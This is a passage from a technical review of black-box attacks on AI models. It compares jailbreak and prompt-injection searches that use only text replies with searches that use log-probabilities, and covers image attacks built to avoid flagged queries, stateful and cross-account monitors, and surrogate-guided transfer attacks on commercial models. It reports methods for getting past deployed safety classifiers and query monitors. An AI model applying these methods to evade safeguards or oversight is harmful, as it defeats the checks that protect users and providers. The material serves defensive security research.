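| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | Not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |

Log-probabilities did better than text by one test case on GPT-4o, 43 to 42, and text did better by one on GPT-4o mini. A sample of 56 is too small to show that the two methods are equally good. For GPT-4o, a simple 95% confidence interval runs from an 18-point advantage for log-probabilities to a 14-point advantage for text. Even the 14-point gap on Llama could easily be due to chance. Two of the Llama figures are possible with 57 test cases but not with 56, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same set.

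The text-only search roughly doubled the success rate on both Claude models. The Claude rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's because the researchers varied the injected instructions and gave Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini extra protective instructions.

### Jailbreaks

The jailbreak tests used 50 harmful requests and allowed up to 200 queries for each. For the log-probability version, the researchers reran an attack from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024). The attack places the request in text tailored to the target model, adds a string of tokens, and changes the string at random, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with a word that signals agreement. The text-only version started from the same tailored text.

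| Model | Before the search | With log-probabilities | With text only | Mean queries, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

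The averages in the last column must exclude failed searches, because 30 of the 50 searches on Claude Sonnet 4 failed, and if each used its full 200 queries, they alone would bring the average to 120. With failures counted this way, the attacker would need about 380 queries per success on Claude Sonnet 4 and nine on GPT-4.1 mini.

On the first three models, both versions succeeded on every request, so the success rates can't show which was better. The log-probability version might have finished much sooner, but the table doesn't give its query counts. The success rates differ only on GPT-4.1 mini, where the text version succeeded on 21 more of the 50 requests, a gap far too large to put down to chance.

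### Why text seemed to beat log-probabilities

An attacker who sees log-probabilities also sees the text and can ignore the log-probabilities, so the best attack with both can't do worse than the best attack with text alone. The result on GPT-4.1 mini therefore shows that the log-probability attack was weak, not that hiding log-probabilities helps attackers.

The researchers suggest that pushing the model towards an agreeable opening may trigger its defences, while a request to compare two prompts looks harmless. But the two versions also had different goals. According to the paper's appendix, the text-only search on GPT and Claude models looked for prompts less likely to produce the model's usual refusal opening. An attacker with log-probabilities could have pursued the same goal by lowering the probability of the refusal's first word.

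Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, provide more evidence that the standard goal, a stock phrase of agreement, is a poor one. They ran gradient-based searches on Gemma 3 12B and tested the resulting strings on 100 new requests. The median score rose by more than half when the search aimed instead for the words that a version of Gemma without its refusal training would have used.

The log-probability attack may also have had too few queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps and ten restarts, though most requests needed only one restart. They also found that GPT-4 Turbo returned different log-probabilities for identical requests, even at settings meant to remove randomness. That noise can hide a small improvement.

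The text-only results limit how much log-probabilities could have helped on GPT-4.1 mini. Text alone succeeded on 49 of the 50 requests, so log-probabilities could have added at most one more. The successful searches took 4.9 queries on average, and every attack needs at least one, so log-probabilities could have cut that average by at most a factor of 4.9. These limits apply only to an attacker who starts from the same tailored text.

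That text alone can account for much of an attack's success. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test, the 2024 template scored 72% on Gemma without any search, compared with 2% for plain requests with only a meaningless string added. Searching for a better string added about six points at most, although a separate search for each request might have added more. A template's success also depends on the model. On GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and colleagues' standard template never worked before the search, while a version written for that model worked 72% of the time.

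Zhang, Ding and colleagues tested two models without the template, starting from random tokens. On Llama 3.1 70B, the attack still succeeded on every request, and the average number of queries rose only from 15.2 to 16.6. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, the success rate fell from 100% to 78% and the average rose from 12.5 to 27.9 queries.

Repeated attempts could also explain part of the success. On GPT-4.1 mini, the tailored text worked 28% of the time before the search. If each attempt independently had a 28% chance of success on every request, the attacker would need 3.6 attempts on average, and 98% of requests would succeed within 12. These figures are close to the reported ones, although the calculation assumes the attacker uses no feedback. The log-probability attack's 56% success rate is evidence against this explanation, unless that attack tested fewer of its prompts in full.

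Repetition is less likely to explain the result for Claude Sonnet 3.5. If each attempt worked 8% of the time, a success would take 12.5 tries on average, but the chance of all 50 requests failing before the search would have been only 1.5%. A second search that made the same random changes but ignored the comparisons would have shown how much the feedback contributed.

### Images, where log-probabilities helped more

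The image tests give a cleaner comparison because both versions used the Square Attack. The researchers took 57 ImageNet photos, allowed 1,000 queries for each, and let each pixel value change by up to 32 brightness levels. An attack succeeded if the model answered that the object shown in the photo was absent.

| Model | With text only | With log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
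| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% |

Attacks using log-probabilities did better than attacks using only text replies on five of the six models, usually by a wide margin, though the margins shrank when the attacker started from an image that fooled similar open models. Text-only attacks did better on Llama 3.2 90B, where the score-based search must again have been weak. Targeted attacks, which had to make the model misidentify the image as a particular object, worked on the Qwen and Llama models only with log-probabilities.

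Image attacks may depend more on scores because they progress through many small changes. On Qwen, the comparisons were least reliable when two images had similar logits. Changing a few tokens of a prompt can have a much larger effect than a small change to an image, and most of the successful jailbreak searches needed only a few changes.

### Models that can't or won't compare

Withholding log-probabilities protected the smallest model most. Qwen2.5-VL 3B picked the first image in a pair whatever the order, so its text replies gave the attacker no useful information. The gap between attacks using log-probabilities and those using text replies was 88 points on that model and 35 on the 72B version, which was better at comparing images.

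Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way. The Qwen results support this conclusion, but the Claude results are mixed. On images, the text-only attack succeeded 46% of the time on the small Claude Haiku 3.5 and 26% on Claude Opus 4. On jailbreaks, it succeeded much less often on Claude Sonnet 4 than on Sonnet 3.5. A more capable model may be better at making comparisons but still be harder to jailbreak.

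Other models refuse to compare. GPT-4o mini consistently refused in the jailbreak tests, but it made comparisons for prompt injections and images. The jailbreak table omits this model, although withholding log-probabilities may have made a large difference on it.

The researchers propose training models to make such refusals more often, so that they don't give feedback that could guide an attack. Providers could also restrict statements of confidence on security-sensitive questions and look for long runs of similar queries. These measures could hinder developers who have good reasons to ask a model which of two prompts works better.

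An attacker can also get the comparisons from a different model. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, had GPT-4o mini judge which of two prompt injections was more likely to work on the target, and used its log-probabilities to turn each verdict into a finer score. They then trained a small attacking model on these scores and on whether each attempt succeeded. This method doesn't require the target to compare prompts or its provider to reveal log-probabilities.

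Their tests were also larger, with 949 cases for each of three models and up to 260 attempts per case. The attack succeeded 58% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% on GPT-4.1 nano, but only 11.5% on GPT-5 nano. The best ready-made injections reached 24%, 20% and 1.6%, respectively. Given the low rate on GPT-5 nano, the 2025 results may not hold for newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, was both the newest target in that year's jailbreak tests and the hardest to attack.

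### Why the tenfold estimate can still hold

Kaneko and Baldwin's tenfold saving from logits can be real even if text-only attackers sometimes do as well as those with log-probabilities, because the text-only attackers in the two studies had different information. Those in Kaneko and Baldwin's study had to estimate the missing score by sampling ordinary replies, while those in the other study could ask a single comparison question instead.

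The searches also had different starting points. Kaneko and Baldwin ran GCG and PAIR jailbreaks from plain requests, while Zhang, Ding and colleagues made random changes to text that already worked on some models. A text-only attacker who starts that close to success needs fewer queries, so log-probabilities can save fewer.

The two studies also measured different things. Kaneko and Baldwin counted queries, while the later study mainly compared success rates within a fixed limit, which can miss differences in speed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only search took 32 queries on average. If the log-probability search took three, it would be about ten times faster, but both success rates would still be 100%.

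GPT-4o mini is the only model that appears in both studies, and it refused to compare jailbreak prompts. An attacker with access to no other model would have had to learn from GPT-4o mini's ordinary replies.

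## Counting the queries that get flagged, 2023 to 2026

Comparisons of attacks usually count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a system whose job is to catch bad content. A social network lets its users upload thousands of ordinary photos, but it may suspend an account after its filter has caught a handful of forbidden ones. They propose that attackers should minimize

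$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra cost of one that the filter flags. What matters is the filter's decision, not what the picture shows. If the filter mistakes a puppy for nudity, the puppy counts as a flagged query. A successful adversarial example doesn't count, because it gets through.

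### Where the flags come from

Label-only image attacks use two kinds of test. One checks with a single query whether a particular image passes. The other measures the distance to the decision boundary in some direction, usually by binary search. HopSkipJump uses 93% of its queries for single checks, mostly to estimate the gradient. OPT, an older attack that measures the distance in every random direction it tries, uses 98% of its queries for distance measurements.

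The filter flags about half of the random samples and about half of the midpoints from repeated halving. HopSkipJump's random samples surround a point on the boundary, so if the boundary is nearly flat there, about half of them fall on the blocked side. In repeated halving, each midpoint is about equally likely to fall on either side.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured this on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photos, treating each photo's original class as forbidden. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach an $\ell_2$ distance of 10 (about seven brightness levels per pixel value) or a maximum change of eight levels in any pixel value.

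| Attack | Limit | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $\ell_2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | $\ell_2$ | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_2$ | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Seeing scores would not automatically reduce the number of flags. Existing score-based attacks typically start from the original image and stay on the blocked side until they succeed, so the filter flags nearly every query. By the earlier calculation for an ImageNet photo, 100 queries with scores give as good a gradient estimate as 183 with labels. If the filter flagged every score query and half of the label queries, the label-only attacker would collect about 92 flags, against 100 for the attacker with scores. But an attacker with scores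 could take the same measurements around an image that already passes, and collect almost no flags. The label-only attacker can't do this, because labels are informative only near the boundary. Hiding scores therefore hinders an attacker more if they are trying to avoid flags.

### Trading flagged queries for harmless ones

Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how attacks measure distance. They compare the task to a puzzle in which you must break as few eggs as possible to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall.

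Suppose an attacker wants to locate the filter's boundary between a passing image and the original to within a thousandth of the distance between them. Repeated halving takes ten queries, and the filter flags about five. The attacker can instead move in small steps from the passing image towards the original, stopping at the first flag. This takes about 500 queries on average but produces only one flag. Taking large steps first, then small ones within the last large step, takes at most about 64 queries and produces two flags.

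They rebuilt four attacks around the one-flag search. In HopSkipJump, they also replaced the single checks with distance measurements, each of which still triggers about one flag but gives the attacker a number instead of a sign. In RayS, the search stops once it has shortened the distance by 10%, often before triggering any flags.

| Attack | Flagged queries, original | Flagged queries, modified | Reduction in flagged queries | Increase in harmless queries |
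|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4,975 | 686 | 7.3 times | 352 times |
| Sign-OPT | 1,528 | about 840 | 1.8 times | 387 times |
| HopSkipJump | 953 | about 610 | 1.6 times | 1,419 times |
| RayS | 244 | 103 | 2.4 times | 3.4 times |

Across all tests, the modified attacks produced 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags than the originals. The largest reduction, for OPT, overstates the improvement because the original OPT was so inefficient. Modified OPT produces only 1.4 times fewer flags than unmodified HopSkipJump.

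The number of harmless queries needed to avoid one flag also varies widely. The modified HopSkipJump sends more than 1.1 million extra harmless queries to avoid about 340 flags, or roughly 3,300 for each flag avoided. That makes sense only if avoiding a flag is worth more than 3,300 harmless queries to the attacker. RayS sends fewer than two harmless queries per flag avoided. A version of RayS that takes large steps and then small ones sends 1.8 times fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer harmless ones than the original.

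### Attacks for any cost ratio

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that harmless queries also use up an attacker's resources, though the modified attacks count them as almost nothing. X, formerly Twitter, limits an account to 2,400 posts a day. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million harmless ones might lose ten accounts to suspensions, but it would need about 400 accounts to send the harmless queries within a day.

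Their framework takes the cost ratio as an input and changes two parts of an attack, the first of which is the distance search. If a flag counts as much as $c$ harmless queries, the attacker tests a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the passing end of the interval to the flagged end, or a tenth of the way when $c = 9$, instead of testing the midpoint. A ratio of 1 gives ordinary halving, and an infinite ratio gives the step-by-step search. At a ratio of 1,000, the total cost of halving is about 2.5 times that of this method.

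The second change is to the gradient estimate. Debenedetti and colleagues had thought it hard to reduce the flags from single checks. Salmani and colleagues reduce them by moving the centre of the random samples away from the original image, so that fewer samples cross the boundary. The attacker then gives each rare flagged sample more weight, much as HopSkipJump does when the answers it receives are uneven.

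If the boundary is flat and a share $p$ of the $n$ samples pass, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

$$\frac{n}{d}\cdot\frac{f(t)^2}{p(1-p)}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $f$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution, and $t$ is the point with a share $p$ of the curve's area below it. When half of the samples pass, this reduces to the earlier result for HopSkipJump. The next table shows what it takes to match the accuracy of 100 ordinary samples. Costs are in units of one harmless query.

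| Share flagged | Queries | Flags | Cost if a flag costs 100 | Cost if a flag costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 5,050 | 50,050 |
| 10% | 186 | 19 | about 2,030 | about 18,800 |
| 1% | 887 | 9 | about 1,770 | about 9,750 |

How far the attacker should move the centre depends on the angle between the gradient and the line to the original image. In practice the attacker can only guess this angle. Salmani and colleagues use a fixed schedule for the guess, which adds a setting to tune.

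They tested the framework on four existing attacks. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distances for two of them on one ImageNet network, with the total cost fixed in each row.

| Cost of a flag | Total budget | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, adapted | CGBA | CGBA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 1.58 |
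| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 | 9.97 | 6.23 |

The adaptation hardly matters when flagged queries are given little weight, but it roughly halves HopSkipJump's distance at the two higher ratios. The choice of attack matters at least as much, since unadapted CGBA still beats the adapted HopSkipJump at a ratio of 1,000. At ratios of 10,000 and above, all four adapted attacks beat the modified HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues, even when harmless queries are not counted.

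### How many accounts an attack consumes

Suppose a provider bans an account after 50 flags. An attack with 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, draws 5,000 flags and uses up 100 accounts. If the attacker could cut the flags by the same factor as the modified HopSkipJump, 65 accounts would be enough. But the harmless queries would rise from 5,000 to about 7.1 million. At X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, 65 accounts would need about 45 days to send them.

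Real limits may be stricter. Debenedetti and colleagues cite Meta's 2023 rules, which restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. They also attacked a commercial nudity detector, allowing changes of up to 32 brightness levels. The ordinary RayS used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the modified version used 311, of which 79 were flagged. At seven flags per account, the ordinary version would need 25 accounts and the modified version 12. These totals assume that an account is abandoned once it is restricted, so an attacker who waited out the one-day restrictions would need fewer.

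A ban after 50 flags would do little against the most efficient recent attacks. The untargeted attack that Liu and colleagues published in 2026 took about 20 queries on average against commercial services. Even if a service flagged every query, the attacker would usually finish on the first account. If the service banned accounts after seven flags instead, the average attack would need three accounts.

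### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A provider can also look for signs of an attacker's search, whether or not its filter flags any single image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019; published at a workshop in 2020) proposed the first defence of this kind against adversarial examples. It looks for the long runs of nearly identical images that attacks such as HopSkipJump send.

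The defence stores each account's queries as lists of 256 numbers instead of as images. A neural network produces the lists, and the researchers trained it to give similar lists to an image and to rotated, cropped or brightened copies of it. When a new query arrives, the defence finds the 50 most similar lists in the account's history and averages their distances from the new query's list. If the average is below a threshold, the provider bans the account.

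At Google's limit of 1,800 requests a minute, a user could send 10.8 million images in 100 hours. Storing the lists for those images would take 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month at the time.

The researchers tested the defence on small photos from CIFAR-10, using targeted attacks and counting each detection as one lost account. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and lost 288 accounts. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed 325,200 queries and lost 6,377. Both attacks lost one account per 51 queries, which is as fast as this defence can act, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. At that rate, the 10,000-query attack in the earlier example would lose 196 accounts instead of 100.

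Attackers who knew about the defence did better but were still detected. The best of them used a second neural network to disguise each query while keeping its label. They succeeded 76% of the time and lost 97 accounts on average. An attacker could also avoid detection by waiting for the provider to delete old queries, but if the provider kept them for 100 hours, attacking one image would take more than a year.

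The defence can't detect a transfer attack, which sends no exploratory queries, or an attack that succeeds within 50 queries. The researchers suggest combining it with training on adversarial examples from other models, which reduced the success of one transfer attack from 59% to 16%.

### The false-alarm problem

Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the defence would flag 0.1% of ordinary training photos. The provider bans an account after a single alarm, so if each harmless query had an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, 63% of users who sent 1,000 queries would lose their accounts. The researchers acknowledge that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

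*Blacklight* (2020) made detection faster and extended it across accounts. It rounds pixel values coarsely, computes hashes for many short runs of pixels, and compares a sample of those hashes with those of all earlier queries. It often detects an attack after a few queries. But it could also flag harmless queries, because security cameras and people who upload several shots of the same scene also send nearly identical images.

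Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied how far a defender can reduce false alarms without missing attacks. In their simplest model, the defence rounds each of $d$ pixel values to the nearest whole unit and flags a query if every rounded value matches an earlier image. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$. If the false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the share of attack queries that the defence detects is at most

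$$1-(1-\alpha)\left[1-\left(2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\right)-1\right)^{d}\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The paper prints a much looser limit. It uses the chance that every value changes, although one changed value is enough to escape.) For a small photo with 3,072 values and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is 99.8% when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 8% when $\beta$ is 0.15. Real defences tolerate more noise because they don't require a complete match. In tests with up to a million images, though, Blacklight and a similar defence called PIHA could detect more attack queries only by raising more false alarms, and more noise made the trade-off worse. Noise also makes the attacker's own measurements less accurate.

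Harmless images that resemble one another still caused false alarms in 2026. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary photos and 2,000 camera stills. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless images in the CIFAR-10 test and 42% in the ImageNet test. These rates depend heavily on the mixture, since stills made up 29% of the harmless images. In a separate test, Blacklight flagged 96% to 100% of the series of camera stills, but at most 18% of the series of unrelated photos. When Lee and colleagues tuned it to raise no false alarms in the mixed traffic, it caught only 67% of attack queries in the CIFAR-10 test and 54% in the ImageNet test.

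Their own defence adds a second check. Once it has found at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the probability the model gives to the first image's label depends on its values for earlier queries. In an attack it tends to, because each query builds on previous answers. Camera stills show no such pattern. The provider can run this check even if it never shows the probabilities to users. The false-alarm rate fell to zero on CIFAR-10 and to 6% on ImageNet, while the defence still caught essentially every attack query, including those from a HopSkipJump variant that can evade Blacklight. However, the researchers sent the attack queries in their original order. They also tested only the first check against OARS, an attack that first probes a defence to learn how much noise it takes to escape detection. A 6% false-alarm rate would also be far too high for automatic bans.

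### Monitoring language-model traffic

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated search that beat two deployed language-model filters while learning only whether each input was flagged. The search used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, on accounts exempt from bans. Because a defence that checks one interaction at a time has trouble stopping such a search, the institute advises providers to monitor traffic in batches for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It gives banning an account after repeated flags as an example.

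If the safeguards had flagged half of those queries and the providers had banned accounts after 50 flags, the two searches would have used up 6,600 and 8,000 accounts. That would stop most people, but perhaps not a well-funded group. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that people used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for distillation.

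Researchers have begun to test monitors that look across accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built tests in which attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Defences that remember earlier queries looked promising. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. They compared it with a standard monitor that sees one conversation at a time, using simulated traffic containing cyberattacks split across several accounts.

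| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts more often as related attempts accumulated, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt after switching accounts. But both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer, and real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. At a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in 14,700 of them.

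Some monitors classify only whole batches of queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes one that compares a batch with past harmless traffic and flags the batch if the difference is too large. This avoids classifying ambiguous single queries, but the flag doesn't identify which accounts to ban.

Khilar's tests on real chat traffic show that detection gets harder at scale. The tests cover people who copy a model by collecting its answers, not jailbreaks. When 50 accounts sent questions from standard datasets, the monitor caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost none. But the 50 accounts made up at least 14% of those monitored. No detector both caught the attackers reliably and kept false alarms low when their share was 2.5% or less, and 50 accounts among 100,000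 would be only 0.05%.

Honest users also coordinate. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and companies run the same scripts from several accounts. In Khilar's tests, groups evaluating the model on a standard set of maths problems set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as groups copying the model.

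## Surrogates for language models, from open encoders to stolen weights

An attacker can test thousands of prompts or images on a surrogate, whose scores are all visible, and send only the most promising to the target. The provider can't monitor the tests run on the attacker's own hardware. The surrogate's scores rank the candidates in place of the target's hidden scores, so the attacker needs only one bit from the target for each candidate sent, indicating whether it worked.

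The number of queries needed to confirm a surrogate's suggestions depends on how well its ranking fits the target. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) measures the fit by the share $\alpha$ of suggestions that do well on the target. If suggestions succeed or fail independently, a 90% chance of at least one success takes 22 queries when $\alpha$ is 10% and four when it is 50%. An attacker who relies on refusals needs about 400 queries to learn which of two prompts is better when they work 10% and 20% of the time. The surrogate figures are optimistic because the suggestions share the surrogate's errors and so tend to fail together.

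### Early attacks that still read the target's scores

The first surrogate-guided searches against commercial language models instead relied on the target's log-probabilities. *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) used an open model, Vicuna-7B, to narrow down possible changes to a prompt, then used the target's log-probabilities to choose which change to keep. It obtained them by requesting log-probabilities together with logit bias, a combination that OpenAI blocked in March 2024.

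On Llama 2 7B, treated as if it were behind the same interface, the attack succeeded on 48% of 50 requests with the surrogate and 26% without it. Both versions could use up to 25,000 queries per request. The surrogate also raised the estimated cost per success from $0.60 to $1.54, partly because the attacker has to pay for the hardware that runs it. According to the paper, the attack can't be used on a service that offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias.

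In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) tried the harder task of making a model output one exact harmful sentence. Their tests on Vicuna 7B show how much the surrogate and the target's scores each contributed.

| Surrogate | Target's scores used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | No | 0% |
| Vicuna 13B | Yes | 38.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, the target itself | Yes | 79.1% |

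A larger model from the same family was useless alone but helped when the attacker used the target's scores to correct its ranking. An exact copy doubled the success rate, and the attacker didn't need the target's scores because the copy's scores are the same.

Hayase and colleagues used Mistral 7B, which has no safety training, as a surrogate for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They considered it unsuitable for a pure transfer attack, but it was good enough to rank candidates. The attack produced 86% of the sentences for at most 20 cents each, although 28% of them needed no search. It also used OpenAI's log-probabilities. OpenAI's March 2024 change made the attack much more expensive, and the researchers left attacks without log-probabilities to future work.

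### Open image encoders against commercial models

By 2025, researchers had used a surrogate to attack a target that returned only text. The clearest tests were on models that accept images. These models first pass an image through an encoder, a network that turns it into numbers the language model can use. Several CLIP encoders are public, so an attacker can search for an image that misleads one of them and hope that it also misleads the target's encoder.

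*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* tested adversarial images built on three CLIP models against ten targets. It then used the same images as starting points for its text-only search, in which the target itself compares two images. As in the paper's other image tests, it used 57 photos, a limit of 32 brightness levels and a cap of 1,000 queries. The table gives success rates for seven of the targets.

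| Target | Transfer alone | Text queries alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92.9% | 50.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% | 35.1% | 80.7% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35.1% | 45.6% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 49.1% | 14.0% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.6% | 26.3% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 75.5% | 47.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 63.2% | 28.1% | 70.2% |

On GPT-5 mini, the transferred images succeeded twice as often as the text-only search, even though checking each image takes one query and the search could use up to 1,000. Combining the two methods succeeded on only five more photos than the transferred images alone.

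On Claude Opus 4, combining transfer with text queries fooled the model on 37 photos, up from 18 with transfer alone. Text queries alone had fooled it on 15, so running the two attacks separately could have succeeded on at most 33. The combination likely did better because a transferred image that fails to fool the target can still be closer to its decision boundary than the original photo, which gives the search a better start. But on two photos for GPT-5 mini and one for Opus 4, the search succeeded only when it started from the original.

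Six of the targets also returned log-probabilities, so the tests show how far a surrogate makes up for not having them. The next table gives the advantage of log-probabilities over text, in percentage points of attack success rate.

| Target | Without a surrogate | With a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 88 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 75 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 35 | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 19 | 12 |
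| Llama 3.2 90B | −18 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 4 |

On average, the advantage fell from 39 points to 16. Without Llama 3.2 90B, on which the score-based search did unusually badly, it fell from 51 to 17. On GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model of the six, the remaining gap was two photos out of 57. Log-probabilities may still have made the search faster.

### Whether similar encoders explain the difference

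Zhang, Ding and colleagues noticed that transfer alone worked much better on the GPT models than on the Claude models. They suggest that OpenAI uses an image encoder very similar to the open CLIP models. The difference is too large to be chance, since even with 57 photos, simple 95% confidence intervals are 60% to 84% for GPT-5 mini and 20% to 44% for Claude Opus 4.

Some evidence suggests that the encoder matters. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studies attacks on AI agents that compare prices. In a test described as preliminary, adversarial images fooled the reference CLIP encoder 82% of the time. The rate was 52% on EVA-CLIP, a close relative, and 45% and 39% on two encoders outside the CLIP family.

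However, a high transfer rate doesn't prove that the target has a CLIP-like encoder. Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder design, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), yet the CLIP images fooled the three Qwen models 67% to 76% of the time, about as often as they fooled GPT-5 mini.

Newer models have also reversed the order. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested targeted transfer on models available in August 2026. They used 1,000 pairs of images and changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels. An attack succeeded if GPT-4o judged the target's description of the altered image to be similar to its description of the chosen one. The surrogates were three CLIP models and two others.

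| Target | Best earlier attack tested | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Claude Opus 5 was easier to fool than any of the GPT-5.6 models with both the old attacks and the new one. Either company may have changed its encoder since the 2025 tests, and the two studies set different goals, so this result doesn't refute the original inference about GPT-5 mini.

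Transfer rates are a poor way to identify an encoder. All the attacks in the table used the same surrogates, but the new attack doubled the success rate on GPT-5.6 by matching details of the two images as well as their overall content, and by making the changes hold up under different lighting and colour. A low rate can therefore mean that the attack was weak. The rate also depends on how a service processes images. In a smaller test on six commercial models, Jia and colleagues applied six kinds of processing, such as compression and smoothing, to the altered images. The average success rate fell from 85.5% to between 58.7% and 80.3%.

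### How similarity affects transfer between language models

With open models, researchers can measure similarity directly. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open language models from three families. They gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded its internal representation of each, then found the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in two models, their similarity is

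$$\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}$$

They then sent each model 10,329 known jailbreak prompts, ten times each. To measure transfer, they paired a prompt that worked on the second model with one that didn't, and calculated how often the working prompt had the higher average score on the first model. This tests the ranking an attacker needs from a surrogate. Some dissimilar pairs ranked each other's jailbreaks well and others badly, but no highly similar pair ranked them badly.

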